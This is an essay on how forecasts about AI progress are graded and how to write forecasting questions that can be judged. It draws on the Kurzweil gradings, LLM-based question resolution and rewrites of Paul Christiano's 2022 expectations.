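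The hardest measure to grade was "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up a company's own research on AI software. A writer at the AI blog Second Thoughts called it the most important part of the forecast and reported that it had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, objected in the comments. Kokotajlo said uplift had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point, because they had since decided that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had thought. Lifland said the 17% referred to pace, not level.

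All this can be true at once, as some invented numbers show. An uplift of 1.30 means research goes 30% faster than it would without AI.

| | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 1.30 | 1.60 | 0.30 |
| Later estimate | 1.05 | 1.35 | 0.30 |

In the later estimate, uplift rises by exactly as much as forecast. But measured from the original starting point of 1.30, it rises by only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted 0.30. The final level of 1.35 is 84% of the predicted 1.60. Lifland wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which would literally mean 83% of the predicted pace. He probably meant 17% of it, since the group later said the pace was much lower for uplift than for the other measures.

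The blogger corrected the post. One of the scenario's authors had said elsewhere that the grade was "arguably" too harsh. I think the grade is fair for the published forecast, which gave a level that AI didn't reach, but a poor guide to how fast uplift is growing. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so even the later estimates are educated guesses.

### How much graders disagree about Kurzweil

Few forecasters have had their work graded as often as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions about 2009. By his own count, he got 102 out of 108 right on one list and 127 out of 147 on another. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the book's predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark them as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. He gave each volunteer the statements in a different random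 order so that they wouldn't all grade only the beginning of the list. Nine of the 18 people who signed up did some grading. A separate group did the same on Youtopia, a volunteering website.

| Grader | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, on 147 predictions | 86% | 14% | – |
| Armstrong, on ten statements | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 12% |
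| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% | 13% |

Undecidable statements explain only a small part of the gap. Even if all of them had been counted in Kurzweil's favour, his score from the nine volunteers would have been only 54%.

His 86% also includes some partial credit. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who counted 115 of the 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Without those 12, which the State of AI report would have marked as misses, the figure is 78%.

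Readers of Armstrong's post suggested other reasons for the gap. Kurzweil often wrote sentences of the form "X is Y", which can mean that X is always, usually or occasionally Y. One reader thought he called things "typical" when they were only common. Volunteers might not have heard of new technology that already existed, and Kurzweil might have overestimated how widespread some of it was.

A forecaster's score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50%. He would score zero if the passage were graded as a single prediction about intelligent roads, with the easy claim about local roads treated as a qualification.

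Graders may also agree too readily with whatever they read. A commenter on *Kurzweil's predictions* proposed showing some graders the opposite of each prediction, such as "Technology X will not be ubiquitous", without telling them its source. If 60% of one group accept a prediction and 55% of another accept its opposite, the total of 115% shows that some graders accept vague statements in either form.

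Volunteers later graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. They marked 12% as true, 12% as weakly true, 15% as weakly false and 52% as false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. All 34 graders agreed completely on only five statements, all of them false and most of them about virtual reality. They disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student without a computer was "rarely an issue". The statement doesn't specify how rare the problem must be or which students to count.

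People can also agree on the grades and disagree about the forecaster. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", because his predictions were specific enough that getting even 30% right was much better than chance. Holden Karnofsky, who reviewed the records of several futurists on his blog Cold Takes, found them reasonable overall but admitted that there is no clear numerical standard for a good record. Luu concluded that the futurists' record was bad. He also pointed out, as *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* recounts, that Karnofsky's view of Kurzweil relied on two earlier analyses by other people.

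### Who should decide

Forecasters know best what they meant, but they also have the most to gain from a generous verdict. To limit this problem, the State of AI report never edits a prediction after publication and gives a reason for each verdict. It still tells readers to treat its partial verdicts "with appropriate suspicion".

Outsiders can be biased too, especially if they choose which forecasts to grade. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, but warned that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and specifies in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the standard later.

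Two forecasters can also agree on a referee. Taylor quotes a $1,000 bet about whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030. The bettors didn't define "interesting" but agreed to accept the opinion of a mathematician who posts as littmath. The bet will almost certainly resolve if he is still willing to answer, but the bettors are now partly forecasting what he will find interesting.

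Metaculus sometimes does something similar by appointing a "resolution council", a person or group that decides a question that is hard to define. In a panel, individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But a panel can't cancel a bias that its members share. Armstrong's two groups of volunteers differed by 12 percentage points on how much Kurzweil got right, so adding more people to either group might only have made that group's answer more precise.

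A forecasting platform usually has no stake in a particular forecast and can apply the same rules to thousands of questions, but it still can't resolve all of them. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, even though people check the wording before each one opens.

Language models are much cheaper judges. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

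An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The agents had made four mistakes. They got one yes and one no wrong, and they answered two questions that they should have annulled. From this sample, the researchers estimate that the agents make mistakes on 4.9% of questions, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 8.4%. That estimate is lower than Metaculus' 8%, but the range is wide enough that the true rates could be about the same.

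The agents rarely ruled that a question had no answer. They annulled only five of the 1,499, all through the tiebreaker. If 3.9% needed annulling, the right number was about 58. The Gemini agents tended to rely on short extracts from search results without checking whether the question allowed that source. One question asked whether a US government page had listed certain road safety grants before the end of 2025. The Gemini agents looked at the page as it stood in January and accepted its "last updated" date, while Opus 4.5 either found archived copies from the right period or recognised that it couldn't check.

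They also had trouble confirming that something hadn't happened. If the United States had attacked Greenland, it would have been widely reported, so finding no reports is good evidence that it didn't. Finding no reports is much weaker evidence that the Treasury didn't add five names to a sanctions list. Many forecasts about AI are hard to check in the same way, because a company can build a system without announcing it.

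The 4.9% error rate probably doesn't apply to most public forecasts about AI. The researchers started with 14,073 questions, kept only those that their software rated as clear and easy to resolve, among other criteria, and then removed duplicates. Looser forecasts are harder for models to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* used two models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, to help grade a forecast that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party. Fable thought this had probably happened without anybody documenting it, and Sol thought it probably hadn't. *Hurtling through 2026* leans towards Sol's view but grades the forecast "unclear". Fable also thought at first that AI could already make a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt, but when asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

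### Questions that never resolve

Forecasters can't wait until 2100 to be scored on a question such as whether humanity will go extinct by then, and if it did, nobody would be left to score them. In 2021 Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't talk to each other, and score each person by how close they come to the other group's median forecast. If the members of the other group are well informed and trying to be accurate, the best way to predict their answer is to think hard about the question itself.

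The researchers tried this on questions that did resolve and found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. But those questions resolved quickly, and people may be much worse at judging rare events decades away.

The main weakness is that the method rewards agreement even when everybody is wrong. Suppose a forecaster has found a good reason to put the risk of extinction at 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 2%. If the score is the squared distance from that median, she expects to lose 0.0324 points by reporting 20% and nothing by reporting 2%, so she does best to report 2% unless she thinks the other group has found the same reason. With an ordinary question, the outcome would eventually show whether she was right to disagree. Here the two groups can go on agreeing about 2% and scoring well indefinitely, whether or not 2% is right.

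## Writing a forecast about AI progress that can be judged

Judges would have much less to argue about if forecasters settled the population, the definitions and the source before publishing. Paul Christiano offered to do something like this in May 2022, in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. He invited Oliver Habryka to make predictions about the next five years, listed six things he expected, and said he would put numbers on any that Habryka disputed. Neither followed up with numbers in that thread.

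The five-year period was stated in the invitation, but the list itself has no dates. If the period also applies to the list, it ends in May 2027. If it doesn't, nobody can ever say that an expectation on the list has failed.

| What Christiano expected | What he left open |
|---|---|
| Big models "will still be where it's at" | Whether they need the best scores, the most users or the most revenue, and how big is big |
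| Compute budgets and team sizes continue to grow | Whose teams, by how much, and whether one bad year matters |
| Improvements from cleverness continue to shrink | What counts as cleverness, and whether its gains shrink in themselves or only next to the gains from more computing power |
| Individual researchers gain influence in absolute terms and lose it in relative terms | What influence is |
| AI tools become twice as useful over "more like a year than a week" | Useful to whom, and on what measure |
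| AI contributions to AI research look similar to human ones "in various ways" | Which ways, and how many |

The fifth expectation rules out only very fast improvement, although it looks the most precise because it mentions two lengths of time. Even a doubling that took ten years would be more like a year than a week. The cutoff is also unclear, because a doubling in three months is closer to a year if we compare ratios (13 times a week, a quarter of a year) and closer to a week if we subtract.

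"Influence" can mean a share of the work or of the power. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Hiring more people reduces each founder's average share of the work but doesn't affect those votes.

Christiano was more specific about the effect of cleverness in another discussion that year. He expected new ways of applying very large models to cut the computing power needed for an impressive demonstration by a factor of two or perhaps ten, not a hundred. A new method that cut it by a factor of a hundred would prove him wrong.

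### Rewriting "team sizes continue to grow"

Christiano could have written the first draft below in 2022. The second is a new forecast, so he should get neither credit nor blame for it. The probabilities in both are examples.

| Part | First draft, for May 2022 | Repaired draft, for October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or whoever takes over their work on models |
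| Measure | People listed as contributors to a new language model | Staff who mainly design, train or test models, with two half-time staff counting as one |
| Threshold | More than 100 people at two of the three | Growth of at least 50% since the end of 2026 at more than half of the companies with a figure |
| Source | The companies' technical reports | Each company's written answer to the same question about both dates |
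| Date | 31 May 2027 | 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | 85% | 70% |
| Adjudicator | Nobody named | Three people with no stake in the companies, named in advance |
| If the source disappears | No rule | Total staff in official filings, except for Google, with growth of at least 100%; annulment if fewer than two companies have a figure |

The first draft seems to have come true by July 2025, when Google published more than 3,000 names for Gemini 2.5. OpenAI had already listed 290 for GPT-4. But DeepMind merged with another Google laboratory in 2023, and the draft has no rule about whether the merged laboratory still counts as DeepMind. Companies also choose whom to list, so a company could pass the threshold by listing more people.

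A company could also stop publishing such lists. Something similar happened in a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk categories in April, so the question never got an answer. The survey also used OSWorld, a test of how well AI uses a computer, and the people who run it changed most of its tasks in July, halfway through the forecast period.

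Employee counts in official filings are harder to inflate than contributor lists. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports, citing Anthropic's prospectus, that the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, 5.6 times as many in 21 months.

That number includes lawyers and salespeople. According to Mint, yearly revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the latest year, and much of the hiring may have gone into selling Claude and helping customers. The repaired draft therefore counts only the people who work on models. If a company won't give that number, the draft uses total staff and requires more growth, except for Google, where most employees have nothing to do with building models.

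The filings might also be unavailable. When Anthropic (2026) announced the prospectus, it warned that the registration of its shares wasn't yet effective, and if the company cancelled the sale it might never publish an annual report. The draft therefore needs a rule for that case too.

A threshold of 50% is arbitrary, but without a threshold, a single new employee would be enough to confirm that teams "continue to grow". Whether teams will grow by 50% is also uncertain, since companies whose AI systems do more of the research may decide they need fewer researchers.

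### Rewriting "in various ways"

Christiano's last expectation can't fail as worded, because any two things are similar in various ways. His other writing from 2022 is more specific. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a month later, he wrote that AI improving itself would most likely look like AI systems "doing R&D in the same way that humans do". Elsewhere he expected them to work by trying lots of things and taking small steps, and to rely heavily on human oversight.

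He contrasted this with an idea he remembered from Yudkowsky's older writing. Yudkowsky suggested that people are bad at programming because they lack a "codic cortex", a part of the brain that handles code as the visual cortex handles sight, and that an AI could have one. Such an AI might program in ways no human would think of. Christiano's expectation can therefore be read to mean that skilled people would recognise the AI's work as the kind of thing they do themselves.

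| Part | First draft, for May 2022 | Repaired draft, for October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Code merged at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | Changes to model-training code that AI systems at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic submit for review between July and September 2028 |
| Measure | The share that AI wrote | The share that two outside engineers, who don't know the author, both think a skilled colleague could have written |
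| Threshold | At least 50% at one company | At least 80% of the share for human-written changes from 2024, at one company |
| Source | Company statements | An outside evaluator's report on 200 AI-written and 200 human-written changes |
| Date | 31 May 2027 | 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | 50% | 75% |
| Adjudicator | Nobody named | The same panel of three |
| If the source disappears | No rule | The same test on public machine learning projects; annulment if nobody can establish who wrote the changes |

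The first draft has come true, since Claude was writing well over half of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026. But it doesn't test Christiano's claim about what AI contributions look like, because it measures only how much AI contributes. An AI with a codic cortex and a baffling style could also have made it come true.

The repaired draft compares AI's work with people's because engineers don't always think well of each other's code either. If engineers accept 90% of the human-written changes, the AI-written ones need a 72% acceptance rate. The human sample comes from 2024, when AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code.

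An earlier fix counted only merged changes, which would have favoured Christiano because companies tend to reject changes their reviewers can't follow. The strangest work would have dropped out before the count. Counting everything AI systems submit avoids most of this problem, though a company may still train its AI to write in a style people like.

The draft deliberately excludes quantity. A critic could fairly object that no human team has produced code as fast as Anthropic's engineers now do with Claude. Christiano didn't say whether speed was one of his "various ways". A forecaster who thinks speed matters should write a separate question about it.

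If the true share is 72%, the result from 200 changes would usually fall between 66% and 78% by chance alone. A result near the threshold is therefore weak evidence, but the panel should still apply the threshold as written.

The test requires a company to let outsiders read its most valuable code, which looks less far-fetched than it did in 2022. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a commitment to take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company. He also thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, which would make the test's result matter to people beyond Christiano and Yudkowsky.

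### Common faults in forecasting questions

Both first drafts failed in common ways. In 2019 a firm called Parallel listed the usual faults of questions about AI, and all of them appear in questions about who drives progress.

An ambiguous question contains a term with several meanings. In "Will a small lab match the best models by 2028?", "small" could refer to staff, money or chips. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the taxi company Waymo will "expand to London", which could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger. These events could be months apart. FutureSearch, which sells forecasting software, suggests a simple check for its users: read the forecasters' reasoning. If the forecasters argue about what the question means instead of what will happen, the wording is too loose. A question writer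 can do the same check by showing a draft to a few colleagues.

A question is underspecified if its terms are clear but it has no rule for something that could easily happen. For example, the question "Will an independent team of ten release one of the ten best models by the end of 2028?" has no rule for a team that Google buys a week before the release.

Some questions can resolve because of events that have little to do with what the forecaster wanted to know. Parallel's example is "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" If the US government had taken over General Motors to save its car factories, the answer would arguably have been yes, because General Motors also did research on self-driving cars. "Will one person release a top-ten model?" could resolve to yes because somebody made a trivial change to a free model and uploaded it under their own name.

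The answer to a question can also depend mostly on something its readers don't care about. Whether AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds depended largely on whether anyone competent entered the yearly contest. Whether ten people build a leading model may likewise depend largely on whether an investor lends them the chips. Terraform and Goldhaber's *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* presents a database of 76 questions about AI progress, one of which addresses this problem. That question is whether an AI will score 70% on a high school mathematics exam, but it also resolves to yes if a council of experts thinks it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a system if it tried.

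A badly chosen number can make a clear question uninformative. Parallel's *Best practices* warns against asking when AI could do 100% of jobs, because the answer may depend on a few unusual jobs such as underwater basket weaving. "Will AI do 100% of the research at any AI company by 2028?" has the same flaw, since one task that is hard to automate could keep the answer at no for years.

These faults overlap, as Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* notes of its own similar list. Fixing one can also cause another. For example, if we exclude trivial changes from the question about one person's model, we have to define "trivial".

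### A shared dictionary

Forecasters could save much of this work by sharing definitions, and Parallel's *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) was an attempt to provide them. Each entry has a definition with examples and non-examples. Forecasters who use the dictionary add a tag with its version number, such as "ai-dict-v0.3.0", so that their forecasts keep their original meaning if someone later improves a definition. Parallel's *Guidelines* also call for a caret (^) after any term that forecasters use in their own sense. Entries should link to archived copies of web pages, so that a judge can see what forecasters saw.

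Parallel defines a "single actor" as a recognised legal entity, which excludes an informal project within an organisation. If a team of nine people at OpenAI wrote a decisive program, the actor would be OpenAI. A forecaster who thinks the nine deserve the credit would need to use the caret.

Other entries still needed work. The entry for AI "progress" is labelled "unclear". Another entry defines a "job" as an occupation on an official US list, and gives machine learning developers as an example of workers missing from that list. A forecast of when AI will do 95% of jobs would therefore have left them out if it used this definition.

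The Dictionary also never settled how to handle terms like "AGI". Parallel's *Open Problems* considers numbering the rival definitions, or writing a term like a mathematical function with its assumptions in brackets. High-level machine intelligence would become HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), meaning a system that outperforms the median employee in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. "Small team" could be written the same way, with one number for people and another for budget. Readers would then see at once when two forecasters meant different things.

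Nobody seems to maintain the Dictionary any more. Its site still offers version 0.3.0 with a 2019 copyright notice and describes that version as not yet stable. An undated page by Parallel says that David Manheim is actively developing the Dictionary, but the site shows no later release. Anyone can still use the definitions, as long as they include the version number. Without a version number, the tag refers to the latest stable version, and no stable version seems to exist.

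### When a precise question misses the point

The best objection to making forecasts precise is that they can lose their meaning in the process. In an online discussion of forecasting, one participant imagined somebody in 1970 predicting that more future progress would be in computers than in rockets. That prediction would clearly have been right, but it is hard to write a test for it even now. The participant then listed ways a detailed test for human-level AI could go wrong. For instance, the test requires a two-hour conversation, and the actual one might last an hour and fifty minutes. The most likely problem was that whoever had the AI wouldn't bother to run the test.

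Good Judgment, a forecasting company, calls this problem the "rigor-relevance trade-off", and *Improving judgments of existential risk* lists it first among ten challenges for the field. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* gives the example of a business that wants to know about future "market conditions". A forecaster can give the business a precise probability about the average US tariff on Chinese imports on a certain day, but that may be of little use to it.

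The survey for 2025 shows that a forecast question can have a clear answer without settling the broader claim it is meant to test. It asked 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, to predict the best score on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems on which 1 represents the level of human experts. The median forecast was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. These scores don't establish that AI had overtaken experts at AI research or that forecasters had predicted this. Epoch AI warns that a good score doesn't mean AI can automate AI research. The test's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. The final score also came from only five of the seven problems.

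The survey's benchmark questions were also poor at separating people who disagreed about the future. Half of the forecasters expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and the rest expected them later. The two groups averaged −0.014 and +0.059 on the benchmark questions, a difference that could easily be chance. People who agree about next year's test results can still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the world, because they disagree about what the tests measure.

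The forecasters were much less accurate about revenue, which was the year's biggest surprise. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in yearly revenue, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. Anyone who had asked only about benchmarks would have missed this error.

### A basket of four questions about small teams

Another participant replied to the 1970 example by suggesting several questions. The forecaster could have predicted what share of the economy computers and rockets would each make up, how many people would own a computer and how many would fly in a rocket, and how fast the cost of each technology would fall. A fourth question compared growth in the power of the most powerful computer with growth in the longest distance a rocket had travelled. This question is flawed because Voyager 1, launched in 1977, sets a new distance record every day without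 any improvement in rockets. The other three questions don't have this problem, and computers would easily have outpaced rockets on all of them.

Good questions for a basket are ones whose answers would change somebody's mind. To find such questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would have significantly changed participants' views about the risks of AI. Habryka and Christiano could have done the same on a small scale by each naming one result that would make him give up his view.

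For "small teams drive AI progress", suppose that a small team has at most ten people and that the claim covers 2027 and 2028.

| Question | What counts in favour of small teams | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Can they reach the frontier alone? | An independent organisation of at most ten people trains a model from scratch that is no more than 12 months behind the best | Tests chosen in advance, run by outsiders |
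| Whose methods do others adopt? | At least six of the ten new methods that leading models use most come from papers with at most ten authors | The models' technical reports |
| Do large companies still need more people? | The repaired forecast about growing teams fails | Company answers or filings |
| Whom do researchers credit? | Most of 200 randomly chosen conference authors name a small team's work as the main advance of the two years | A survey in early 2029 |

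Only the first question requires a team to be independent. In the second and fourth, ten people inside Google count as a small team, because the claim is about who does the work.

The results will probably be mixed, and people on both sides will point to the questions they won. The forecaster therefore needs to publish rules for interpreting the results before they come in. Here the claim means that most important advances come from small teams, which only the second and fourth questions address. The forecast has come true if the answers to both favour small teams, has failed if both go the other way, and cannot be judged if they split.

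The other two questions can't change that verdict, but they help explain it. If small teams win on methods and in the survey while large companies keep growing, small teams have the ideas and large companies build the models. If an independent team also reaches the frontier, small teams can manage without the large companies. If only the first question favours them, a small team can reach the frontier, but small teams don't drive progress.

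Using two questions protects against mistakes only if they tend to go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each has a 30% chance of wrongly favouring small teams. Both will do so 9% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if the errors always occur together. Their errors will probably overlap somewhat here, because researchers may judge a team's size by the number of authors on its paper.

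The forecaster also has to give a probability for the overall verdict. Someone who gives the second and fourth questions a 40% chance each could consistently put the chance of winning both anywhere from 0% to 40%. That chance is 16% only if the two questions are independent.

The evidence public in October 2026 isn't enough to reach a verdict on the past two years using the basket. The s1 team was small enough for the first question, but it started from Alibaba's model instead of training its own. On the third question, Anthropic's hiring is evidence against small teams, but one company isn't enough to settle it. Answering the two questions that decide the verdict would require a count of adopted methods and a survey of researchers, which somebody would have to organise.
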